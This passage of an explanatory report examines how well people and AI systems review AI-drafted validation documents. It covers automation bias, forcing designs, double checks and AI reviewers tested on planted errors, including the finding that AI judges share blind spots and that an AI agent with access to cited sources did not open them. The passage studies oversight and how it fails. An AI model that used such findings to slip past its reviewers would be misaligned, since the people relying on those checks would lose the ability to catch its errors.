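Validation specialists may respond differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. It suggests many online participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice. Forcing may help such people by getting them to think, which a conscientious reviewer already does. The error in the picture was also visible, whereas nothing in the audit-trail test shows that a check is missing.

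### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An experiment tested whether answering first helped medical professionals and found no benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 people: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

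The AI's reliability then fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and classified the recording themselves before they saw the verdict, and could then change their answer.

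Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not help overall. Averaged over both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the verdict first.

The experiment does not conclusively show that answering first does harm. The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spread of scores, runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points, which also makes a large benefit from answering first unlikely in that block.

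Participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's verdict did not decline significantly across the blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones because they gave up correct answers to match the AI. When the AI is always wrong about a question with two possible answers, its verdict contradicts only correct first answers, so changing an answer to match it always introduces an error.

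Afterwards, only 12.5% of the participants, three people in each group, reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in the first answer fell sooner than trust in the AI did, although accuracy held steady. The advertised 96% may have made each disagreement look like the participant's own mistake. This fits Lee and Moray's older finding, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), that people tend to follow automation when they trust it more than their own judgment. Schlicker and colleagues call their explanation tentative because it comes from exploratory analysis.

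The study has other limits. Many participants were still in training, and they judged isolated recordings without seeing a patient. The AI's reliability always fell very quickly and in the same order. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, the study cannot separate their effect from that of an AI that was always wrong. Validation reviewers also rarely use a tool that fails this badly. More often, the tool is usually right and has made one mistake. Reviewers might be more likely to keep their first answer in that case, because the tool would not have contradicted them ten times in a row.

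Schlicker and colleagues think answering first could also help preserve diagnostic skill, which the experiment did not measure, though it would take more time per case. They also suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, are better placed than individual physicians to notice a failing system. The drug company with the packaging site found its tool's fault through this kind of monitoring.

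### Keeping the first answer

If people abandon good first answers when they see the AI's, one remedy is to stop asking the same person to revise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. A person still approves the final choice, but without the AI's influence. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. According to the study, advice works less well because people can't tell good advice from bad well enough and, overall, follow it too little. The first block of the heart-sound experiment is consistent with this, since people with a 90% reliable AI scored only 81%.

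A company could borrow the principle for test cases, although a test case is harder to combine with a second opinion than a choice between "normal" and "abnormal". Before seeing the draft, the reviewer lists the properties that a good test must check, and the system locks the list. If the list includes "a change made by an administrator leaves an entry" and the draft has no step for that, the reviewer can't approve the draft until somebody adds the step or records why the test doesn't need it. This prevents a reviewer who doubts the item after seeing a polished draft from dropping it unnoticed. Listing the properties takes less time than writing the whole test. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

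### Evidence that is cheap to check

Asking reviewers to point to evidence could help those who don't know what a test should check, if they are given a list of required properties and don't have to rely on memory. A company could keep a standard list of what every audit trail must do, and the approval form could show one row for each property, with an empty field for the step that tests it. For the thin test, a reviewer could fill in the row "entries exist" but would leave "nobody can switch the log off" blank. The substantive omission would then also be a structural error, an empty field that software can flag. Reviewers can defeat the form by entering an irrelevant step, but a colleague can check a step number in seconds, unlike a general assurance that the test is adequate.

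The experimental support is indirect. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, reviews several experiments, including five studies with 731 people. Across those five, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the task. A validation tool should therefore quote the relevant line of the specification next to each claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to search a 200-page file.

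The evidence for withholding part of the help to make people think is weaker. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The partial explanations reduced overreliance. But according to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete ones did, so more effort for the reviewer is not an advantage in itself.

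An enforced delay adds effort without giving the reviewer any information. The 30-second wait was one of the designs that helped in the meal experiment, perhaps because people used the time to form their own answer. In the rare-target searches by Wolfe and colleagues, however, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find more targets.

### Questions about the case

Reviewers can tick a standard checkbox out of habit more easily than they can answer a question about the specific document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts based on those plans contained the same errors.

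One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "proceed". There were no wrong answers, and people could choose from ready-made options, so they could answer without much thought.

Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and those who were asked "what if" accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. The abstract's claim that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" sounds stronger than these results. Participants still considered the "what if" questions more helpful, another sign that reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which form works.

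A second analysis, adjusted for tasks and participants' traits, contradicts the raw results. It ranks the assumptions group as the least accurate of the four, the opposite of the raw result. It also finds that accuracy was higher on tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show it was lower. Both reversals would appear if the analysis had counted accurate answers as inaccurate. If so, the assumption questions did lead to more accurate answers than clicking "proceed". Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the contradiction, the study only weakly supports using any particular question.

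Forcing designs have also failed in a higher-stakes setting. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and the failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition.

In validation, the usefulness of a question depends heavily on who writes it. If the drafting tool left immutability out of its test, it will probably also leave it out of a question it generates about that test. Questions based on the risk assessment avoid this problem because that document starts from what could go wrong. For example, a reviewer who tries to answer "Which step would fail if an administrator switched off the log?" will find that no step in the thin test would.

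### Who has to do the writing?

In the emissions experiment, people who had to type in a correction flagged fewer claims. Many approval forms create the same incentive, because approving takes a click while rejecting requires a comment or a correction.

A small extension of the earlier cost model shows how this works. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a test case is faulty. *M* and *F* are now the reviewer's own costs of a miss and a false alarm in minutes, *a* is the writing time for an approval and *r* the writing time for a rejection. Approving costs the reviewer *a* + *p* × *M* minutes on average, and rejecting costs *r* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rejecting is cheaper when

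*p* > (*F* + *r* − *a*)/(*M* + *F*).

Suppose that a miss costs the reviewer 60 minutes and a false alarm 10:

| What the form requires | Suspicion needed before rejecting pays |
|---|---|
| No writing | 14% |
| A ten-minute correction for each rejection | 29% |
| A five-minute reason for each approval | 7% |
| Five minutes of writing either way | 14% |

When rejecting a test requires the ten-minute correction, a reviewer who thinks the test has a one-in-four chance of being faulty will approve it. Requiring a reason for approval reverses the incentive, but it can go too far. If the reason took ten minutes and rejecting took none, a reviewer who cared only about time would reject everything. If approving and rejecting require equal writing, the requirement doesn't change which one the reviewer chooses.

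Requiring a written reason can change how willing reviewers are to reject, but it helps them tell good tests from bad ones only if writing the reason makes them notice something. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. Students received eight suggestions from a language model for revising their writing, some sound and some flawed. Those who had to justify their decisions in writing accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions than those who only chose, but still accepted the sound ones. The odds ratio for this difference in effect between flawed and sound suggestions was 0.18. If acceptance of sound suggestions did not change, that ratio would correspond to a drop in acceptance of flawed ones from, for example, 70% to about 30%. Even so, 15.6% of responses in the justification group accepted all eight suggestions.

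This is the most encouraging result for Henrichmann's proposal, because if the students had simply become more likely to reject suggestions, they would have accepted fewer of the sound ones too. But students revising their own writing know what they meant to say, and eight suggestions are far fewer than 200 test cases.

No known study has directly tested requiring written reasons for approvals instead of rejections. Such a study would need to compare four versions of the same form, with reasons required for approvals only, for rejections only, for both or for neither. It would also have to run long enough for habits to form, since the main worry is that after a month reviewers will write stock reasons such as "Test covers requirement and expected results are clear", which fits almost any test case, including an inadequate one.

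A chatbot makes the problem worse because it can quickly write a specific, fluent reason for approving the audit-trail test. This takes seconds, which brings *a* close to zero and removes both the incentive and the thinking. A ban would be hard to enforce, so it is better to ask for something short that reviewers can produce faster than they could write a prompt, such as the number of the step that would catch a shared account.

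Requiring reasons for approval also takes a lot of time because most drafts are good. At five minutes each, writing reasons for 190 sound test cases takes almost 16 hours. If reviewers gave reasons only for the 40 test cases that a trigger flags, they would spend at most 3 hours and 20 minutes. They could still approve the rest with a single click, provided that rejecting one of those drafts is just as quick and somebody else writes the correction.

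### Accountability for accuracy

A form can require a reason, but people may write a better one if they expect someone to ask about it. Much of the research on this uses simulated flying. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the basic task, in which 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the experimenter told them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

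These students underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was right 94% of the time. Their doubts did not protect them, so a company can't rely on sceptical reviewers to check more.

In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

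The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios, and telling them that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said that they felt accountable did better, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. A plausible reason for the difference is that pilots already feel responsible for an aircraft through their work, whereas students start with no responsibility for a simulated one. Validation specialists resemble the pilots because their signature already makes them responsible, so another reminder on the approval screen will probably do little.

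An incentive for accuracy helps only partly. In the third study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points without the incentive and by about 11 with it. The advice also reduced how often people withheld judgment by 30 points, and the incentive did not change that. An approval form that offers only "approve" and "reject" makes this worse. An "I can't tell from this evidence" option would let a reviewer pass the audit-trail test to someone who knows the system, as long as using it doesn't count against the reviewer.

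All of this applies when people know in advance that they will be held accountable for how well they decide. Blame after an incident instead falls on whoever signed the document that happened to cause harm, while equally careless reviewers whose documents caused none hear nothing. It is also too rare to affect daily work much. If an escaped error took up ten hours of the reviewer's time but only one in ten ever came to light, the expected loss would be one hour per escaped error. In the earlier example with that loss, a reviewer did best by not checking at all when 5% of drafts were faulty.

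Rare blame can still motivate reviewers if it is severe, but severe blame also gives them a reason to reject anything doubtful and to keep quiet about mistakes they discover later. The company then loses the reports that could have shown it what its tool gets wrong.

Reviewers could instead be held accountable for accuracy through a short conversation. Each month, someone picks a few approved test cases at random, before anyone knows whether they contain an error, and asks the reviewer to show how the evidence supports the approval. Reviewers know when they sign that any test case they approve might be picked. For the audit-trail test, a reviewer who answered that "the log had entries in it" would learn before an inspection that this was a poor answer.

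## Does a second reviewer help, whether a colleague or another AI?

When a reviewer can't defend an approval in the monthly conversation, the error has already gone through. A second reviewer might have caught it before the signature. Henrichmann therefore recommends peer review, and he accepts a second AI as a check if it is independent of the first. The benefit of either depends mostly on whether the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first.

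### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose two reviewers each find 50% of the errors in a package. If their misses are independent, the second finds half of the errors the first missed, and together they find 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. In the example with 10 faulty test cases, that is 7.5 errors instead of 5.

Errors differ in difficulty, however. Suppose that 4 of the 10 are hard, so that each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding them, and the other 6 are easy, with a chance of about 77%. Each reviewer still finds 5 on average. The pair finds 19% of the hard errors and about 95% of the easy ones, which makes 64% overall. Neither reviewer has copied the other, but both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. If *p* is each reviewer's chance of finding a particular error, the share that the pair misses is

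(1 − average of *p*)² + variance of *p*,

which here is 0.25 + 0.107, or about 36%. The more the errors vary in difficulty, the less a second reviewer adds.

Effort matters as much as variation in difficulty. If all errors are equally difficult but each reviewer tries less hard because there is a second one, and so finds 40% instead of 50%, the pair again finds 64%. If the errors vary in difficulty and each reviewer also finds a fifth fewer of them, the pair finds only 57%.

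Adding a second reviewer also has to be a better use of time than letting the first reviewer work longer. Under Lijo's search formula, a reviewer who finds half of the errors in six minutes per test case finds 75% in twelve minutes. Two equally skilled, independent reviewers who spend six minutes each also find 75% together. A colleague is therefore more useful than extra time only if they bring something the first reviewer lacks, such as knowledge, fresh attention or a different way of checking.

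### Less effort when others are checking

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it with 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to verify an automated system's diagnoses by opening the raw data. Of 144 diagnoses, people with sole responsibility fully checked 112 on average, while people who believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses fully checked 85. Each pair covered 125 on average, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked. That was not significantly more than one person checked alone. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137.

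The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured effort but not missed errors. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both. People who shared the check and expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, so the pair did no better than one person. People who shared the check but expected individual feedback after the experiment did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person.

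Adding reviewers can make a review less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews do worse. A validation document that needs five signatures could have the same problem if each signatory assumes that the others have read it.

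Validation reviewers usually work one after another. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this arrangement with 60 people who searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, although their computers weren't connected and Cymek combined their results afterwards. When the second inspector saw nothing of the first one's work, neither searched less than people working alone. Solo inspectors found 39.8% of the targets and these pairs found 70.9%, slightly more than the roughly 64% that two independent solo inspectors would find.

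In another experiment by Cymek, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. Still, pairs found 67% of the nine targets, compared with 36% for solo inspectors, so the marks did not obviously hurt detection.

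These participants had no other tasks. In an earlier study where people did several tasks at once, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results cut their checking considerably. Cymek also cites an experiment on checking documents, the task closest to validation. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

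A machine can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, all in the last quarter of the session. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those 5 on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. A supervisor could not have seen the difference in an activity log, and the students apparently didn't notice it themselves. A reviewer who reads test cases after a traceability agent has passed them is in much the same position.

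### Nurses, physicians and radiologists

Hospitals have required two nurses to check certain drugs for decades, on little evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them randomised. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs given after a single check and 2.12 after a double check, a reduction of 29%. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

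How much a second nurse helps depends largely on what that nurse does. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one in a simulation. *Double checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Most double checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and they had no benefit over a single check. The study was observational, so nurses may have double-checked the riskier doses more carefully. But the result is what one would expect if the second nurse mostly confirmed the first one's answer.

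Staff record many double checks that they barely carry out. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items a double check should include. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists the usual obstacles as interruptions, high workload, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the check isn't needed.

Specific instructions can help a second reviewer catch errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports detection rates from 15% to 95% across several studies. In one of them, a simulation, a second nurse used a checklist to look for wrong-patient errors. The detection rate was 15% when the checklist had no prompt to verify the patient's identifiers and 80% when it did. A peer reviewer asked to "please check" a test case is closer to the 15% condition than one who has to name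 the step that would reveal a shared account.

2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a cluster-randomised trial in which there were fewer adverse events when pairs of emergency physicians systematically discussed each other's patients. Most of the reduction was in near misses.

Double reading of mammograms has a mixed record. Cymek cites studies in which two readers found slightly more cancers than one, a study that found no difference, and another in which additional false alarms outweighed the gain. One comparison found that hiding the first reader's result marginally improved detection but slightly increased false alarms. In MASAI, dropping the second reader for most women did not clearly increase missed cancers, but the software may have compensated for the missing reader.

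### Setting up a peer review

The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. Suppose the first reviewer catches 50% of errors, and reading "adequate" lowers the second reviewer's chance of catching an error the first one missed from 50% to 20%. The pair then finds 60% of errors instead of 75%. To avoid this, the company can give both reviewers the draft, the requirement and the risk assessment at the same time, and hide each verdict until both reviewers have submitted theirs.

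Each reviewer should also write separate notes before they talk, including what a sound test would have to check. A confident colleague can easily talk someone out of a vague doubt, but a written objection is harder to drop without an answer. Separate notes also show what each person contributed, so reviewers can get individual feedback. In the 2018 experiment, expecting such feedback was enough to restore people's effort.

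The company then needs a rule for disagreements. Take the package with 4 hard and 6 easy errors, and suppose that each reviewer also flags 5 of the 190 sound test cases, independently of the other:

| Rule | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound test cases rejected, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 5.0 | 5 |
| Reject if either reviewer objects | 6.4 | 10 |
| Reject only if both object | 3.6 | Almost none |
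| A third person settles disagreements | 5.9 | 2 |

The last row assumes that the third person, who sees both sets of notes, upholds 80% of the real errors and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. That person would have about 13 disagreements to settle. Rejecting a test case only if both reviewers object catches fewer errors than using a single reviewer. Few companies would choose that rule, but a company follows it in practice if a lone objector usually gives way in the meeting.

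Reviewing all 200 test cases twice doubles the time, so it makes sense mainly for the functions that could do the most harm. The second reviewer should know different things from the first, because a colleague with the same gap in knowledge would pass the same weak test.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use on everything, and several 2026 studies tested them with planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review them, some of which were the same model with different settings. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the weakest caught 30. All eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

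All eleven systems missed the same 7 of 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed fewer than one error in 6,000. All 7 errors were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged the missing statement, although a careful reviewer should wonder whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results.

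Pooling also creates work, because somebody would have to sort through the comments. The eleven systems wrote more than 3,600 on the ten papers, many presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. The original papers already had flaws, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be right.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did count false alarms. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave twelve AI reviewers both the faulty copies and clean ones. The best system in each field found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean papers were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

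Citation errors were the hardest to catch in astrophysics, because recognising one often requires reading the cited paper. SKEPTHICAL, a system the researchers built, always retrieves the cited papers, and it found 47% of these errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have retrieved them too but never did, and it found at most 27%. An AI that reviews test evidence should therefore be required to open the screenshots and logs, because giving it access does not ensure that it uses them.

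In the same study, SKEPTHICAL's misses were almost unrelated to those of Claude Code with detailed instructions, for both citation and numerical errors (a correlation of about 0.04 in each case). SKEPTHICAL was better at citations. Claude Code wrote small programs to recalculate figures and found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with SKEPTHICAL's 80%. Combining their flags would have caught about 60% of the citation errors and 98% of the numerical ones. Both systems used the same Claude model, although SKEPTHICAL also used others, so different methods may matter more for independence than different vendors.

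Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reviewer can point to in the text. The planted errors did not include missing controls or inadequate experiments, the closest scientific equivalents of a test that checks too little.

### How AI judges handle omissions

Fox and colleagues tested omissions directly, using 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single planted error. AI judges read the conversation between doctor and patient and scored each note. When the error was an addition or alteration, different judges scored the faulty note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as false statements, though their task was different.

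In practice, a judge sees one note without the other version to compare it with. The two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes but also flagged 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times didn't make the judge usable. Having the AI first list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note helped, because the list gave it something specific to look for when a missing fact left no text to examine. One version flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

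Most of these judges ran without extended reasoning, to match the cost of routine use, and a judge from a second model family did somewhat better. More capable settings may therefore narrow the gap between omissions and other errors. But the procedure can only find facts that are in the source. To find what the audit-trail test misses, the AI would need the risk assessment or the company's standard list of audit-trail properties.

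### Nine judges worth two votes

More AI reviewers add little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers' families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 such pairs, and 100 people had labelled each one. Kohli took the majority label as correct and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

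effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ ("phi") is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges of this kind would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. Independent judges would have agreed on a wrong answer for fewer than 0.1%. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member. People disagree on many of the pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Human annotators also share errors, but less than the models do. Kohli's corresponding figures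 for them ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three sets.

Litvak's systems, by contrast, caught far more errors together than the best one did alone. The apparent contradiction arises because the studies combined the answers differently. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, while Kohli's judges voted, so the majority could overrule a single judge who was right. If nine independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of finding a hard error, at least one will find it 61% of the time, but a majority will do so only about once in 1,100 attempts. A company should therefore use additional AI reviewers to raise objections, which a person or a fixed check then examines. It should not clear a document because the AI reviewers agree.

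According to Henrichmann and O'Connell's interview, real independence between AI systems requires different models and an adversarial setup, in which one system must find fault with the other's work. Kohli's results suggest that different models alone are not enough. Henrichmann adds that the mere appearance of a second opinion is worse than none, because it makes people feel safe.

He could be right about weak checkers. Suppose a reviewer finds 50% of errors alone. If the reviewer relaxes after an AI check as much as the students who followed the robot, who detected about a fifth fewer errors, that falls to 39%. The AI then has to find at least 18% of the errors to make up for the lost effort if its misses are independent of the reviewer's, and more if the two tend to miss the same errors. One of Fox's ordinary judges found 8.3% of omissions while flagging 6.5% of complete notes. Assuming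 independent misses, the reviewer and that judge together would find about 44%, less than the reviewer alone. With the fact-listing procedures instead, they would find 54% or 62%. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because they combine experiments on circuit boards and clinical notes.

### The case for replacing human review

If reviewers miss so much, perhaps companies should stop relying on them to find errors. The programmer Glyph argues this about software in *What Is Code Review For?*: "Code review is not for catching bugs." People tire, overlook what they aren't looking for and stop noticing what they see repeatedly. Glyph would leave logical errors to automated tests, common mistakes to *linters* (programs that look for known bad patterns) and common security problems to scanners. Human reviewers would share knowledge and notice which errors keep getting through, so that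 someone can build a check for them.

Glyph considers this even more important for code written by AI, because a model does not learn from a reviewer's comments as a colleague would. Each discovered error should lead to a new automated check. A validation department could do the same. If a reviewer notices that an audit-trail test omits administrators, the department could add "administrator changes leave an entry" to its standard list and have software reject every later test case that has no step for it.

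Another argument for automating review is the volume of AI output. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of AI agents to work on scientific problems. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, papers and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They expect machine-checked proofs and AI reviewers to take over part of that work, but leave open how much and with what error rate.

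The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, by the lecturer Jeremy Grifski, rejects both human and AI review. Grifski argues reviewers are rarely thorough, lose their skills when they only review, and can't keep up with the volume of AI output. He admits he skims other people's code and trusts the tests. He thinks a second model only passes the problem on, so people should do the work themselves. His doubts about human review fit much of the experimental evidence, but he is too dismissive of AI reviewers. The best AI reviewers in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues found most of the planted errors and raised few false alarms.

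An automated check can only confirm what somebody decided to check, and this is the best reply to the case for automation. Gusev and Bernal Neira give an example from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim. Similarly, a program can confirm that the tester opened the log and saw entries, but not that this was the right thing to test.

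Part of that question can be automated too. Software engineers sometimes break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail, a technique called *mutation testing*. In a test copy of its system, the laboratory could switch off logging for administrators and then run the AI's audit-trail test. If the test still passes, it is inadequate. This would catch the thin test more reliably than reading the document, and nobody would have to judge the test's wording. But someone has to think of the fault first, and some vendors don't let customers disable such functions even in a copy.

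Separate drafting is another option. PHUSE, an industry association for clinical data science, notes that the UK medicines regulator's guide to clinical practice suggests *double-programming* as well as peer review. In double-programming, two people independently program the same analysis and compare the results. For validation, one AI could write a test from the requirement and another could write one from the risk assessment, without seeing the first. If only the second test includes an attempt to edit the log, comparing the two would point to the omission in the first.

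### Matching the checker to the error

A drug maker can't drop human approval altogether, given FDA's demand in the Purolea case that a person clear every AI output. It can still decide which errors its reviewers should spend their time on:

| Error | Main check | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link, wrong identifier, or a test that nobody updated after a change | Fixed program | Make sure that the program reads the current documents |
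| Figure or statement that contradicts its source | Script, or an AI that has to open the source | Settle disputed flags |
| Fact that is in the source but missing from the draft | AI that lists the facts and looks for each one | Decide which omissions matter |
| Known property that the test doesn't check | Standard list, or a run against a deliberately broken copy | Keep the list and the faults up to date |
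| Need that nobody wrote down | Person who knows the work, starting from the risk assessment | Find the need and add it to the requirements |
| Doubt about whether evidence is adequate or a deviation matters | Two people with different knowledge and separate notes, if the risk is high | Make the decision and record the reasons |

AI reviewers can help with the last two rows by suggesting properties to consider. But if they work from the same incomplete requirement as the drafting tool, someone who uses the system every day may still have to supply what is missing.

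## How can an organisation measure how many errors its reviewers catch?

After matching each kind of error to a checker, an organisation still needs to measure how many errors get past the check. In Henrichmann and O'Connell's interview, Henrichmann advises companies to count both the errors that reviewers catch and those they miss, because otherwise "you are assuming detectability". Reviewers' corrections show how many errors they caught. Missed errors are harder to count because no one has found them yet, but a company can estimate their number by planting errors, reviewing approved work again, comparing what two reviewers found, or waiting for errors to appear in use.

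Under PIC/S's draft text on AI, a model in a critical application has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how well that process performed. Similarly, a laboratory that never measured how well it reviewed human-written test cases can't tell whether AI drafts have made its reviews less effective.

### Figures that can't replace a detection rate

An approval rate doesn't measure how many errors reviewers caught or how many were present. A 95% approval rate could come from careful reviewers checking a good tool's drafts or from careless reviewers missing a poor tool's errors. Review time is no better a measure, since participants in the emissions experiment took equally long on average whether their answer was right or wrong.

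The number of errors found gives the laboratory at least half of the information it needs. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes how some software companies compare this number with their historical average. They take a high count as a sign of a poor document and a low count as a sign of a poor inspection. This works only if documents vary less in quality than inspections do. After an upgrade to the drafting tool, for example, a fall in corrections could mean better drafts or less careful reviewers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) warns that setting a minimum count tempts inspectors to stop once they reach it.

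Reviewers' own impressions are also doubtful evidence of how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. They were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Briand and colleagues cite a more favourable study, in which inspectors' estimates of their own effectiveness had a median error of zero. Individual estimates could still have been far off, though, because a median of zero only means that overestimates and underestimates balanced out.

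### Planted errors

Suppose a company plants 20 errors in a set of drafts and its reviewers find 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%.

Twenty seeds are a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated measurements. For a share *p* of *n* seeds, one good formula, the Wilson interval, is

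[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

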